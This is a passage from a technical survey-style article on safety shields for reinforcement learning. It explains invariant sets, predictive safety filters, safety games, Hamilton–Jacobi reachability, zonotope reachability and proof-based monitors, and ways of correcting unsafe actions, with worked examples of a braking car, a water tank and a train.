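2. The real next state $s_{t+1}$ is in $F(s_t,a_t)$. This is the conformance assumption.
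3. Since $\varphi(s_t,a_t)=1$, all of $F(s_t,a_t)$ lies in $S_\varphi$. This assumes that the safety function is valid.

Hence $s_{t+1} \in S_\varphi$, and the argument repeats.

The induction also proves that any sequence of approved actions is safe, so the agent can choose freely among them. The assumption that the shield knows the state is demanding in practice. Krasowski and colleagues require the perception system to be correct within known noise bounds and point out that someone must verify this too. If the car's sensor can be wrong by one cell, the check must pass for every distance consistent with the reading.

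Krasowski and colleagues make an exception for the last state of a finite episode, which must be in $S_s$ but needs no safe action because no action follows it. With one step left, a check that uses this exception would approve braking at $(2,3)$, since the episode ends at $(0,2)$ without a crash. This is harmless in a simulator that then resets the car, but a real car would still be moving at speed 2 right in front of the wall. For a physical machine, the exception makes sense only if something makes the machine safe when the episode ends.

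The proposition also doesn't show how to find a useful safety function. A function that returns 0 for every action is valid, but then $S_\varphi$ is empty and the proposition applies to no starting state. Krasowski and colleagues describe two ways to obtain a useful one, which differ mainly in when the computation happens.

### Membership in a set computed beforehand

One way to check an action is to compute a control invariant set in advance. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a set in which every state has a permitted input that keeps the system in the set. When there are disturbances, the input has to do this for all of them. If the set also lies within the safety constraints, the system can stay safe forever. The car's safe states form such a set. During operation, the shield only has to check that every possible next state is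 in the set.

Krasowski and colleagues use this form for their simulated drone. At each step, the shield computes all states the drone could reach by the next step under any permitted disturbance. Their invariant set has flat faces, so for each face, the shield only has to check whether the reachable set's furthest point in that direction lies beyond the face. This takes little time, and the shield doesn't have to predict beyond the next step.

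Computing the set is the computationally demanding step. Schoellig and colleagues explain that Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method that works backwards from the forbidden states on a grid, approximates the largest possible set, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Krasowski and colleagues consider it infeasible for more than four variables. The method they use for the drone can handle more, but converting the set into a list of faces takes too much computation in higher dimensions.

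Fixing the shape of the set in advance makes the computation faster, but according to *Computing control invariant sets of nonlinear systems* (2022), the resulting sets are overly conservative. For the car, a rectangular set would contain speeds from 0 to some maximum $V$ and distances of at least $D$. A car at distance $D$ and speed $V$ moves $V-1$ cells closer even if it brakes, so it leaves the rectangle unless $V$ is at most 1. A shield based on such a set would limit the car to speed 1 even with the wall a thousand cells away.

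The computation can also produce a set that excludes the starting state, as happened on some of the coarse grids that Brorholt and colleagues tried. In that case, the proof guarantees nothing about the system. A more dangerous failure occurs when the surroundings change. If somebody parks a lorry in front of the wall and the shield still measures the distance to the wall, it will approve actions that lead to a collision with the lorry.

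### Prediction that ends in a safe state

Alternatively, the shield can do the work during operation by predicting what happens if the system takes the proposed action and then follows some further sequence of actions for a fixed number of steps. It approves the action if all predicted states are safe and the last ones lie in a terminal set, a control invariant set that is usually small and simple. For the car, the terminal set could be all states in which it is stationary and has not crashed.

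Suppose the car at $(4,2)$ holds its speed once and then brakes. On the dry road, it passes through $(2,2)$ and $(1,1)$ and stops at $(1,0)$, so the shield allows the action. On the slippery road, it may be at distance 2 or 1 after the first step, and at distance 1, 0 or −1 after the second. A distance of −1 is a crash, so the shield blocks the action. These results are the same as before, but the shield did not need the formula for the car's safe states.

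The terminal set is essential. If the shield predicted only two steps and did not require the last state to be in the terminal set, it would approve the acceleration at $(5,2)$, because the car has not yet crashed at $(2,3)$ after one step or at $(0,2)$ after two. A three-step prediction would reveal this crash, but at higher speeds a crash can become unavoidable more than three steps before it happens.

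With a terminal set, each successful check gives the shield a complete plan that ends somewhere the system can stay. After the first action, the rest of the plan is still valid, and the terminal controller can extend it by another step. The algorithm in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) therefore follows the previous plan towards the terminal set when it cannot find a new plan for the proposed action.

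The two forms of check are closely related. *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) explains that the states from which a backup controller can safely bring the system into an invariant set within a given time form a larger control invariant set. Prediction therefore tests membership in this larger set without computing it explicitly. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that this avoids computing the largest invariant set.

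The horizon, the number of steps the shield predicts, determines how much larger the set becomes. If the car's shield predicts only two braking steps after the proposed action, it will never let the car reach speed 3, even with the wall a hundred cells away, because stopping from that speed takes three steps. A longer horizon removes this restriction but requires more computation at every step.

Computation time also depends on how the shield searches for a plan. Finding the best sequence of actions requires solving an optimisation problem at each step. Schoellig and colleagues note that if the dynamics and constraints are linear, this is a quadratic program, which is standard and comparatively easy to solve. If the dynamics are nonlinear, the problem is nonconvex, and a solver may fail to find a plan even if one exists. Simulating one fixed backup controller takes less computation. In *Backup-Based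 Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran such a check every 50 milliseconds on a simulated car with eight state variables, twice as many as Hamilton–Jacobi methods can usually handle. The check took 2.64 milliseconds on average, but it followed a single trajectory without disturbances. A check that covers every disturbance has to predict sets of states, which takes longer.

A check based on one backup controller can also reject actions needlessly. Kim and colleagues simulated a robot in a narrow hallway with a side pocket where it could hide from a moving obstacle, which was as wide as the hallway and faster than the robot. One check tested whether the robot could follow its normal controller for a tenth of a second and then retreat safely to the pocket. The normal controller passed on 55.3 percent of steps, and the robot never reached its goal. A second check also allowed the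 robot to continue for up to ten seconds before retreating. The normal controller passed this check on 87.5 percent of steps, and the robot reached its goal. The second check approved more steps because a later retreat can succeed where an immediate one would fail.

Kim and colleagues found that trying the later retreats one after another took 10.86 milliseconds on average, compared with 1.31 for the simpler check. Running the simulations in parallel reduced the time to 1.30 milliseconds. These results come from five trials with a fixed normal controller, whose future actions the shield can predict. An exploring agent may not take the predicted action on the next step, so the shield would have to store the predicted actions and be ready to carry them out itself.

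Errors in the model can also make the prediction wrong. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) notes that minor deviations can make the filter fail. The machine may end up in a state from which no valid plan exists, and the previous plan may no longer work because it started from a slightly different state. The usual remedy is to predict a tube around the planned path and require the whole tube to stay clear of forbidden states. The guarantee then depends on the tube containing the true path. In the 2018 safety filter, it does so with a specified probability, so the guarantee is probabilistic under the survey's classification.

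Moving obstacles complicate the check even when the model of the machine is accurate. A stationary car is safe in front of a wall but not on a level crossing, so the terminal set may have to change with time. Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to include a time-varying terminal set in the optimisation-based form of the check while preserving Proposition 1. Prediction also cannot rule out unavoidable collisions that others cause, although *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) notes that a longer horizon makes a collision less likely.

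## Methods for computing the safe states and actions

A shield needs a set of safe states to check an action. For the car, that set followed from a formula for the braking distance. Most systems have no such formula, so the designer has to compute the set, or propose one and prove that it works. Safety games compute the set for models with finitely many states. Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs reachability and set-based reachability handle continuous states, and theorem proving also covers systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions. Designers use control barrier functions and predictive control mostly to find the safe action nearest to an unsafe one.

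### Safety games

A safety game needs two inputs, the safety specification and an abstraction of the environment, both in the form of automata. Alshiekh and colleagues write the specification in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. It extends ordinary logic with operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step"). Their water tank holds 100 litres and must neither run dry nor overflow, which becomes G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). To limit wear, the valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds. With one step per second, the rule for closing the valve is

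$$\mathrm{G}\big((\text{open} \wedge \mathrm{X}\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (\mathrm{XX}\,\text{close} \wedge \mathrm{XXX}\,\text{close})\big).$$

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. An automaton can express this rule because its internal state records how long the valve has kept its setting. A list of permitted water levels lacks that history and so could not express the rule. The method only covers rules whose violation shows up after finitely many steps. This excludes "The tank must eventually be full", since the tank could always fill up later.

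The game runs both automata side by side, so each game state $g$ is a pair of one state from each. In every round, the environment picks the next observation $l$, the system picks an action $a$, and the game moves to the state $\delta(g,l,a)$. The computation starts with the set $W_0$ of all game states in which the system has not broken the specification. It then repeatedly removes every state in which some observation would leave the system without a good action:

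$$W_{k+1} = \{\, g \in W_k : \text{for every } l \text{ there is an } a \text{ with } \delta(g,l,a) \in W_k \,\}.$$

The algorithm stops when a round removes no states, which eventually happens because the game has finitely many states. The remaining set $W$ is the winning region, and the shield allows exactly the actions that lead to a state in $W$.

The same procedure finds the car's safe states on a dry road. The first round removes $(0,2)$, where the car hits the wall even if it brakes. The second removes $(2,3)$, where the only action that avoids an immediate crash leads to $(0,2)$. The third removes $(5,4)$, where braking leads to $(2,3)$ and the other two actions lead to states that the first round removed. Each of these states is one cell short of the minimum distance for its speed.

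### The water tank

Between 1 and 2 litres flow into the tank each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litres flow out whether it is open or closed. The game for this tank has 602 states if all violations count as one state and all departures from the abstraction as another. Most of these states are winning. The resulting shield does not let the valve open above level 93. Once the valve has opened because the tank was nearly empty, it must stay open until the level reaches 4.

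Both numbers follow from the three-second rule. Count the level in whole litres, so that it must stay between 1 and 99. If the valve opens at level $L$, it stays open for three seconds. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in each second and none flow out, so the level rises by 6. The valve may therefore open only if

$$L + 6 \le 99, \quad\text{that is,}\quad L \le 93.$$

If the level does reach 99, the valve can close, and the level cannot rise any further.

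Closing the valve also commits the system for three seconds. In the worst case, the tank loses 1 litre each second with nothing flowing in, so the valve may close only if

$$L - 3 \ge 1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad L \ge 4.$$

A valve that has been closed for three seconds can stay closed at lower levels, because keeping it closed commits the system to only one more second. At level 2 it can stay closed, since the level will be at least 1 a second later, but at level 1 it must open. The level cannot fall while the valve is open, because at least 1 litre flows in and at most 1 flows out each second. If both flows stay at exactly 1 litre, the level never reaches 4 and the valve must stay open indefinitely, which is safe.

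### Why the shield blocks no more than it must

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. Suppose it blocks an action after some history of observations and actions. They construct a second MDP in which every next observation the abstraction allows is equally likely. This MDP could also have produced that history, so the shield cannot rule it out.

The shield blocked the action because it would have let the environment force a violation. This takes finitely many steps, each with positive probability in the second MDP. Taking the action there would therefore create a chance of violation that no later choice could remove, so a shield that has to work for every MDP consistent with the abstraction must block it.

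The real tank is only one of those MDPs. If its inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres a second, opening the valve at level 94 is safe, because the level rises to 98.5 at most. The shield still blocks this action, since the abstraction allows an inflow of 2 litres a second. The proof therefore shows only that the shield makes the best use of the abstraction.

### Shields in four kinds of task

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their method on the tank, two grid worlds, a simulated car and a video game. In the 9-by-9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a given order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Computing a shield took 2 seconds for this grid, 0.6 seconds for a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, and less than one second for the tank. In both grids, only unshielded agents received negative rewards.

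The car drove around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels, steered by a neural network that received its position and heading. The shield needed only the sides on which the car was within 60 pixels of a wall, and the game did not have to include the network or the car's exact position. Computing the shield took 2 seconds. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, whereas the shielded one learned faster and never crashed.

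The video game was *Seaquest*, in which a submarine collects divers. The rules required the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out and forbade it to surface without divers while it still had enough oxygen. The shield prevented all violations and left the agent's performance unchanged. The agent learned from screen images, but the shield read the depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator. The experiment therefore did not test whether a shield works when it gets these values from a vision system.

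Shielding also sped up learning in the tank, although agents with and without a shield eventually found an optimal policy. In the larger grid, the agent could submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executed the first safe one. Only the version with three ranked actions and no penalty for unsafe proposals found the best path.

### The cost of a game

Krasowski and colleagues consider this method applicable only to small discrete state spaces, because the computation needed for the offline construction grows exponentially. The bottleneck is the number of states, not the removal procedure, which processes each transition only once if implemented well. One tank with 100 levels is easy to handle, but five such tanks have ten billion combinations of levels. Long specifications can also produce very large automata.

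Brorholt and colleagues extend safety games to continuous systems by applying the same removal procedure to the cells of a grid. A cell stays in the set if some action leads only to cells that are also in the set. During operation, the shield finds the current state's cell and looks up the permitted actions in a table. This is fast, but the table can be too large for a small embedded computer. They converted their shields into decision trees, which find the permitted actions by comparing state variables with thresholds. For the bouncing ball, a tree with 940 nodes replaced 520,000 cells, and using mechanical energy as a coordinate reduced the tree to 49 nodes. The tree saves memory, but the designer still has to solve the game on the full grid first.

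### Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs (HJI) reachability solves a similar game in continuous space and time. The designer supplies equations of motion $\dot{s} = f(s,a,w)$, limits on the action $a$ and the disturbance $w$, and the region in which the system must stay. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes this region by a function $\ell(s)$ that is negative exactly when the state is outside it. $\ell$ is often the distance to the boundary, negated outside the region. The region can have any shape, including holes and separate pieces, as long as it contains its boundary.

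The method computes $V(s)$, the lowest value that $\ell$ ever takes if the system starts in $s$, assuming that the controller acts to maximize this lowest value and an adversary chooses the disturbances to minimize it. The states with $V(s) \ge 0$ form the largest set of safe states in which the controller can keep the system despite any permitted disturbance.

In the car example, $\ell$ is simply the distance $d$ to the wall. The best the car can do is brake fully, so on a dry road

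$$V(d,v) = d - \frac{v(v-1)}{2}.$$

The value at $(5,2)$ is 4 because a braking car stops four cells from the wall. The value at $(2,3)$ is $-1$, so the car cannot avoid a crash. Unlike a winning region, the value also gives the safety margin.

For continuous systems, a program starts from $V(s,T) = \ell(s)$ at some final time $T$ and works backwards by solving

$$\min\Big\{\, \ell(s) - V(s,t),\ \ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_{a}\,\min_{w}\ \frac{\partial V}{\partial s}\, f(s,a,w) \Big\} = 0 .$$

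The first term ensures that $V$ never exceeds $\ell$, so a violation counts even if the system later recovers. The second term describes how the value changes when the controller picks the best action and the adversary picks the worst disturbance. If a safe set exists, the values inside it stop changing as $T$ grows, and the result then holds for all future times.

The solution also provides a fallback controller, which picks the action that raises $V$ fastest against the worst disturbance. Akametalu et al. and Fisac et al. let the learner act freely wherever $V(s) > 0$ and switch to this controller when $V(s)$ reaches zero. Switching there is sufficient in continuous time because the state must reach the boundary before leaving the safe set.

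The rule fails for a controller that decides only at intervals. At $(5,2)$ the value is 4, so the rule would let the car accelerate, but that would take it to $(2,3)$, where the value is $-1$. Every digital controller has this problem to some extent, although it is small if the intervals are short. The controller must switch early enough to allow for the motion between decisions, or the shield must check the possible next states, as in the previous section.

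The memory and computing time this method needs grow exponentially with the number of variables because the program stores $V$ on a grid. With 100 points per variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 values, one with four needs 100 million, and one with six needs a trillion, or about 8 terabytes at 8 bytes per value. The numerical solution is also only approximate between grid points, so a strict guarantee must allow for its error.

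Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the method scales poorly and chose examples with few dimensions. On a real quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, a learning algorithm found a suitable controller for vertical flight close to the ground without crashing. The safety analysis treated the drone as a point mass. Fisac and colleagues also point out that systems with loosely connected parts can be much easier to analyse. For example, if six variables split into three independent pairs, three grids of 10,000 points replace one grid of a trillion points. If the parts influence each other, the analysis has to treat that influence as a disturbance, which makes the safe set smaller.

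### Set-based reachability

A shield can avoid the grid by describing a whole set of states with a few vectors and calculating where the set moves. The usual choice is a zonotope, which consists of a centre $c$ and a matrix $G$ whose columns are vectors called generators:

$$\langle c, G\rangle = \{\, c + G\beta : -1 \le \beta_i \le 1 \text{ for every } i \,\}.$$

Every point in the set is the centre plus some multiple of each generator, with the multiples between $-1$ and $1$. Two perpendicular generators in the plane give a rectangle, and a third usually makes it a hexagon.

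Zonotopes make predictions easy. Suppose the model is $s' = As + Ba + w$, and the disturbance $w$ comes from a zonotope $\langle 0, G_W\rangle$. If the current state lies somewhere in $\langle c, G\rangle$, the next state lies in

$$\langle\, Ac + Ba,\ [\,AG \ \ G_W\,]\,\rangle .$$

The computation multiplies the centre and generators by $A$, shifts the centre by the effect of the action and appends the disturbance's generators. For six state variables and 20 generators, multiplying the generators takes 720 multiplications. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (2022) uses zonotopes partly because adding sets this way takes little computation, and partly because a program can check them for collisions by linear programming, a standard and efficient kind of optimisation.

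The number of generators grows with every step, so for longer predictions a program has to replace the set with a slightly larger one that has fewer generators. For nonlinear systems, it can use a linear approximation and add a set that covers the approximation error. Both measures preserve the guarantee but make the shield more conservative. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the amount of computation grows only polynomially with the number of state variables for most ways of representing sets.

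To check an action, the shield has to establish that the predicted set lies inside the safe set. If the safe set has flat faces, the designer can write it as $\{s : Cs \le q\}$, with one row of $C$ and one entry of $q$ for each face. Krasowski and colleagues approve an action in their benchmark if and only if

$$Cc + |CG|\,\mathbf{1} \le q ,$$

where $c$ and $G$ describe the predicted set, the bars make every entry of $CG$ positive, and multiplying by the vector of ones $\mathbf{1}$ adds up each row. The first term shows how far the centre lies in the direction of each face. The second adds the furthest that the generators can reach in that direction, which happens when each $\beta_i$ is $1$ or $-1$.

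Consider a robot on a factory floor whose coordinates, in metres, must satisfy $x \le 10$, $y \le 10$ and $x + y \le 16$. It chooses a move of up to 1 metre in each coordinate, and then a disturbance shifts it. The matrices are

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix},\quad q = \begin{pmatrix}10\\10\\16\end{pmatrix},\quad G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0 & 0.1\\ 0 & 0.2 & -0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

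The third column of $G$ is a slip that increases one coordinate while it decreases the other. Multiplying gives

$$CG = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0 & 0.1\\ 0 & 0.2 & -0.1\\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad |CG|\,\mathbf{1} = \begin{pmatrix}0.3\\0.3\\0.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The permitted region is a control invariant set because the robot can move back by 0.3 metres in both coordinates from any point in it, which is enough to offset any disturbance.

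Suppose the robot is at $(8.5, 6.2)$ and the agent proposes the move $(0.5, 0.3)$. The predicted centre is $(9.0, 6.5)$, and the left side of the test is $(9.3, 6.8, 15.9)$. All three numbers are within their limits, so the shield approves the move. For the move $(0.8, 0.3)$, the predicted centre is $(9.3, 6.5)$ and the third number is $15.8 + 0.4 = 16.2$, which exceeds its limit. The shield rejects this move even though the centre is inside the region, because a disturbance could push the robot out.

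The shape of the predicted set affects the result for the first move. The zonotope represents the slip as changing the coordinates in opposite directions, so the slip cannot affect their sum. If the shield used only a bound of 0.3 metres on the error in each coordinate, it would have to add 0.6 to the sum, which would give 16.1, and it would reject the move.

The test is fast only if the safe set has few faces. Algorithms for computing invariant sets often return zonotopes, and a zonotope in $n$ dimensions with $p$ generators can have up to $2\binom{p}{n-1}$ faces. That is 31,008 for six dimensions and 20 generators, but about 4.6 billion for 12 dimensions and 40 generators. Listing the faces, as Krasowski and colleagues did for their drone, is therefore impractical for larger systems.

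The alternative is to leave the safe set in generator form and test directly whether the zonotope of predicted states lies inside it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) uses constraints of this kind. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that deciding exactly whether one zonotope contains another is co-NP-complete, so probably no algorithm can do it quickly in every case. But linear programming can check a sufficient condition for containment. This condition may fail even when the predicted set is inside the safe set, so the shield may reject a safe action.

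Zonotopes are convex, meaning they contain the straight line between any two of their points, so they fit curved or hollow sets badly. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022) also uses polynomial zonotopes, which allow products and powers of the factors $\beta_i$, so their boundaries can be curved. Krasowski and colleagues report that this method has worked on simulated quadrotors, in simulated highway driving and on a small physical racing car.

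### Monitors from proofs

Theorem proving uses formulas instead of grids or set calculations. The designer writes the controller and the physics as a short program in differential dynamic logic, a formal language in which programs can contain differential equations. A theorem prover then helps to show that no run of the program breaks the safety rule. Fulton and Platzer introduced this method in 2018.

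Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, explain it with a train that must stop before a point $e$ on the track. The train is at position $x$ with speed $v$. At least once every $T$ seconds, the controller chooses between braking at rate $B$ and accelerating at rate $A$. It may always brake, but it may accelerate only if

$$x + vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e .$$

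The first three terms give the train's position after it has accelerated for $T$ seconds, and the last is the braking distance from its new speed. The statement to prove has the form

$$\text{Init} \rightarrow [(\text{Ctrl};\, \text{Plant})^*]\ \text{Safe}.$$

If the initial condition holds, the train is safe after any number of rounds in which the controller chooses an action and the train then moves.

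The proof needs an invariant, a condition that stays true throughout. Here it is $x + v^2/2B \le e$, which means that the train could still stop in time if it braked now. The designer has to show three things:

1. The invariant holds at the start, which is part of the initial condition.
2. It implies safety. Since $v^2/2B$ cannot be negative, $x \le e$.
3. Every round preserves it. While the train brakes, $x$ grows at rate $v$ and $v^2/2B$ shrinks at rate $v$, so their sum stays the same. If the train accelerates, the condition for accelerating ensures that the invariant still holds at the end of the round.

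The proof covers every action this controller could choose, so the shield only has to check whether the agent's action is one of them. This check, called the controller monitor, always accepts braking, accepts acceleration only if the inequality holds, and rejects everything else. If it rejects the agent's action, the train brakes instead.

Suppose the train travels at 20 metres per second with 230 metres left, $A$ and $B$ are 1 metre per second squared, and $T$ is one second. Braking immediately takes 200 metres, so the train is safe. Accelerating for one second before braking would take $20 + 0.5 + 220.5 = 241$ metres, so the monitor rejects it. Feng and colleagues also describe a version in which the agent can choose any acceleration between $-B$ and $A$. If the train follows commands exactly, that version's monitor would accept accelerations up to about 0.48 metres per second squared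 here.

The monitor evaluates one formula per action, which takes almost no time. The same proof holds for every positive value of $A$, $B$ and $T$ and every position of the stopping point, so it also covers trains with different brakes. The proof also covers the motion between decisions, which the switching rule from HJI reachability leaves out.

Finding the proof is the difficult part, because somebody has to write the model, find the invariant and guide the prover through the steps it cannot complete automatically. For the train, the invariant is just the braking distance. A robot arm among moving obstacles has no such obvious formula, and the prover's arithmetic can require far more computation as the number of variables grows. Applications in reinforcement learning have been simple so far. Krasowski and colleagues report that Fulton and Platzer tested their monitors on adaptive cruise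 control, in which a car keeps its distance from the car ahead. Hunt and colleagues (2021) applied the method to discrete actions and used a fallback controller to replace the rejected ones.

### Comparing the four methods

| Method | States | Scale | Safety rules | Work per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety game | Finite, or cells of a grid | Hundreds of thousands of cells in two dimensions | Any safety property in temporal logic | Table lookup |
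| HJI reachability | Continuous | About four variables | Staying in a region of any shape | Lookup of $V$ |
| Set-based reachability | Continuous | Six variables with the face test, more with other tests | Staying in or out of sets that the chosen representation can describe | Set prediction and a containment test |
| Theorem proving | Continuous and discrete | Depends on the proof | Rules that the designer can state and prove as formulas | Evaluating a formula |

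Even the examples from 2026 are small. Rastgoftar's aircraft had four state variables and Kim and colleagues' car had eight, and neither check allowed for disturbances. Set-based methods currently look like the best option for larger continuous systems with disturbances, provided the safe set has a suitable shape.

If the environment changes, the designer may have to solve a game or compute $V$ again. A proof is more flexible than a table because its formula can contain quantities that the controller measures during operation. Feng and colleagues use this flexibility to relax the shield as the agent learns more about its surroundings.

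One objection to methods that do the analysis during operation is that most give guarantees only over a limited horizon. A terminal set solves this problem, so a shield can combine methods. For example, it can use zonotopes to predict the next few seconds and a braking-distance formula to verify that the system can stop afterwards.

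## Three ways to correct an action

When a shield rejects an action, the system still has to do something. Krasowski and colleagues classify provably safe methods by how they change the agent's actions, regardless of how the methods verify safety. Action replacement substitutes a safe action for an unsafe one, and action projection moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. Action masking lets the agent choose only among safe actions, so no action needs correcting afterwards.

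### How the survey sorted the literature

Krasowski and colleagues searched Scopus and IEEE Xplore for English-language papers on reinforcement learning whose titles contained "learning" and a word beginning with "safe", "verif", "formal" or "shield". They found 620 papers, narrowed them to 160 by title and abstract, and then read those closely to select the 47 that counted as provably safe. The survey excludes methods that only verify a finished policy, and agents that use a model of the dynamics to optimise their policy, though the shield may still use such a model.

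Unbounded disturbances generally make a hard guarantee impossible, but the survey also includes some papers that allow them, because the same methods would be provably safe if the disturbances were bounded. The 47 papers therefore describe methods that can give a hard guarantee under the right assumptions, though some of the papers don't prove one. A search by title also misses papers that use other words, such as "barrier" or "constrained".

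Of the 47 papers, 21 use replacement, 16 projection and 10 masking. Driving is the most common application, with 18 papers, followed by aerial vehicles with 11. Projection papers usually deal with continuous actions, such as a steering angle, while the earlier masking papers all dealt with discrete ones. Few papers include physical experiments. Those that do include two on robot arms, one on a small racing car and the quadrotor study by Fisac and colleagues.

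### Replacement

If $a$ is the action that the agent proposes, the shield executes

$$a^{\varphi} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \varphi(s,a)=1,\\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The replacement function $\psi$ must return a provably safe action. Because $\psi$ depends only on the state, this action may be very different from the one the agent proposed.

One version of $\psi$ picks uniformly at random from the provably safe actions. The other returns an action from a fallback controller or a human supervisor. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a fallback controller is the only feasible option when there is no time to compute the set of safe actions. A shield could also draw random actions and test them one by one, but this works badly if safe actions are rare. If one action in a hundred is safe, a hundred draws will all be unsafe about 37 percent of the time.

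A method by Shao and colleagues (2021) combines both versions. It samples new actions near the agent's proposal and executes the safe one closest to it, or uses a fallback action if none is safe. The survey classifies this as replacement, although it is also a rough form of projection.

There is little evidence on which version works better. Krasowski and colleagues report one comparison, by Ceusters and colleagues, on managing energy systems. Both versions performed better at the start than an agent without a shield, and the fallback controller outperformed random sampling. But this advantage depends on how good the fallback is. For example, if the fallback always brakes fully, a car whose agent keeps proposing slightly too much acceleration will keep stopping.

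### Projection

Projection avoids such large changes by solving

$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{\hat a}\ \mathrm{dist}(a,\hat a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s,\hat a)=1 .$$

The distance between two actions is usually Euclidean. Some discrete actions, such as "open the door" and "call the lift", have no sensible distance between them. The shield also needs the safety condition in a form that an optimisation program can handle. Most methods get this from control barrier functions or predictive control.

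### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function $h(s)$ is positive inside a chosen safe region and zero on its boundary. For the equations of motion $\dot s = m(s) + b(s)\,a$, the action must satisfy

$$\nabla h(s)\,\big(m(s)+b(s)\,\tilde a\big) \ \ge\ -\alpha(h(s)).$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes under the action. The function $\alpha$ is increasing, with $\alpha(0)=0$. Therefore, $h$ can fall quickly far from the boundary but cannot fall at all on the boundary, so the system can't leave the region.

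Take the train from the previous section, which travels at 20 metres per second with 230 metres left and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. Let $h$ be the distance left minus the braking distance,

$$h = 230 - \frac{20^2}{2} = 30 .$$

If the train accelerates at rate $a$, the distance left shrinks by $v$ each second and the braking distance grows by $va$, so $\dot h = -v - va$. With $\alpha(h)=h$, the constraint is $-20-20a \ge -30$, or $a \le 0.5$. If the agent chooses an acceleration of 1, the projection reduces it to 0.5. With the more cautious choice $\alpha(h)=h/2$, the limit is $-0.25$, so the train has to brake gently even though it has 30 metres to spare.

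The constraint must hold at every instant. If the train kept accelerating at 0.5 for a whole second, it would cover 20.25 metres and then need about 210.1 metres to brake, so it would stop 0.4 metres too far along. The theorem-proving monitor, which accounts for the one-second interval, allows accelerations only up to about 0.48. As with the switching rule from HJI reachability, a controller that decides at intervals needs an extra margin or a discrete-time version of the constraint.

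Barrier functions are attractive because they are fast. The action enters the equations linearly, so the constraint is linear in the action, and minimising the squared distance becomes a quadratic program. According to Krasowski and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues sped this up further by training a neural network to predict the correction. The shield shifts the action by the predicted amount and solves the optimisation problem only if the shifted action is still unsafe.

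The hard part is finding $h$. For the train, $h$ cannot be the distance left alone, because that distance changes at rate $-v$, so the constraint would not limit the acceleration. Including the braking distance in $h$ fixes this. Full braking then satisfies the constraint whenever $h \ge 0$, so the train always has a permitted action. In more complicated systems, designers sometimes use a plausible candidate without proving that a permitted action always exists. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) object in *X-Safe* that such a candidate gives no formal guarantee. Moving obstacles make $h$ harder to find. If there are disturbances, the constraint must hold for all of them, which shrinks the set of permitted actions.

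### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter doesn't need a barrier function. It searches for a whole sequence of actions $a_0,\dots,a_{L-1}$ that leads to a terminal set $M$ in which the system can stay:

$$\begin{aligned} \min_{a_0,\dots,a_{L-1}}\ & \mathrm{dist}(a,a_0)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & s_0 = s,\quad s_{l+1}=g(s_l,a_l),\quad a_l\in A,\\ & s_l \in S_s \ \text{ for } l=1,\dots,L-1,\quad s_L\in M . \end{aligned}$$

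Here $g$ is the model's one-step prediction. Only $a_0$ counts towards the distance, so the rest of the plan can be as cautious as necessary without changing the agent's current action.

Suppose the car is at $(5,2)$ on the dry road, five cells from the wall at speed 2, and the agent proposes the same unsafe acceleration. With $L=3$, the nearest action that works is to hold the speed, because the car can then brake twice to stop. It would pass through $(3,2)$ and $(2,1)$ and stop at $(2,0)$. The filter holds the speed now and discards the two braking steps if it finds a better plan at the next step.

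In theory, the optimisation problem has a solution in every provably safe state, but Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors can leave the solver without one. Projection makes this more likely because it usually puts the action on the edge of the safe set. The next state then tends to have few safe actions, and several unsafe proposals in a row can leave almost none. At that point, a rounding error is enough to make the problem infeasible. Projection therefore doesn't remove the need for a fallback controller, because the shield has to use one or follow its previous plan when the solver fails.

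The survey suggests projecting to a point inside the safe set, at a margin from its boundary that the agent could learn. Fisac and colleagues go further and argue that on uncertain real systems, the action that moves the system furthest from danger performs better than the nearest safe action.

### Projection with reachable sets

A third kind of projection uses reachable sets. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues predict the outcomes of all available actions in one computation and use the result to identify the safe ones.

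A robot on a line shows the idea. It starts at 0 and drives for one second at a constant speed between 0 and 2 metres per second. Write the speed as $1+\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between $-1$ and 1, and suppose that noise can shift the final position by up to 10 centimetres. The robot's final position is

$$1+\alpha+0.1\beta,\qquad -1\le\beta\le 1 .$$

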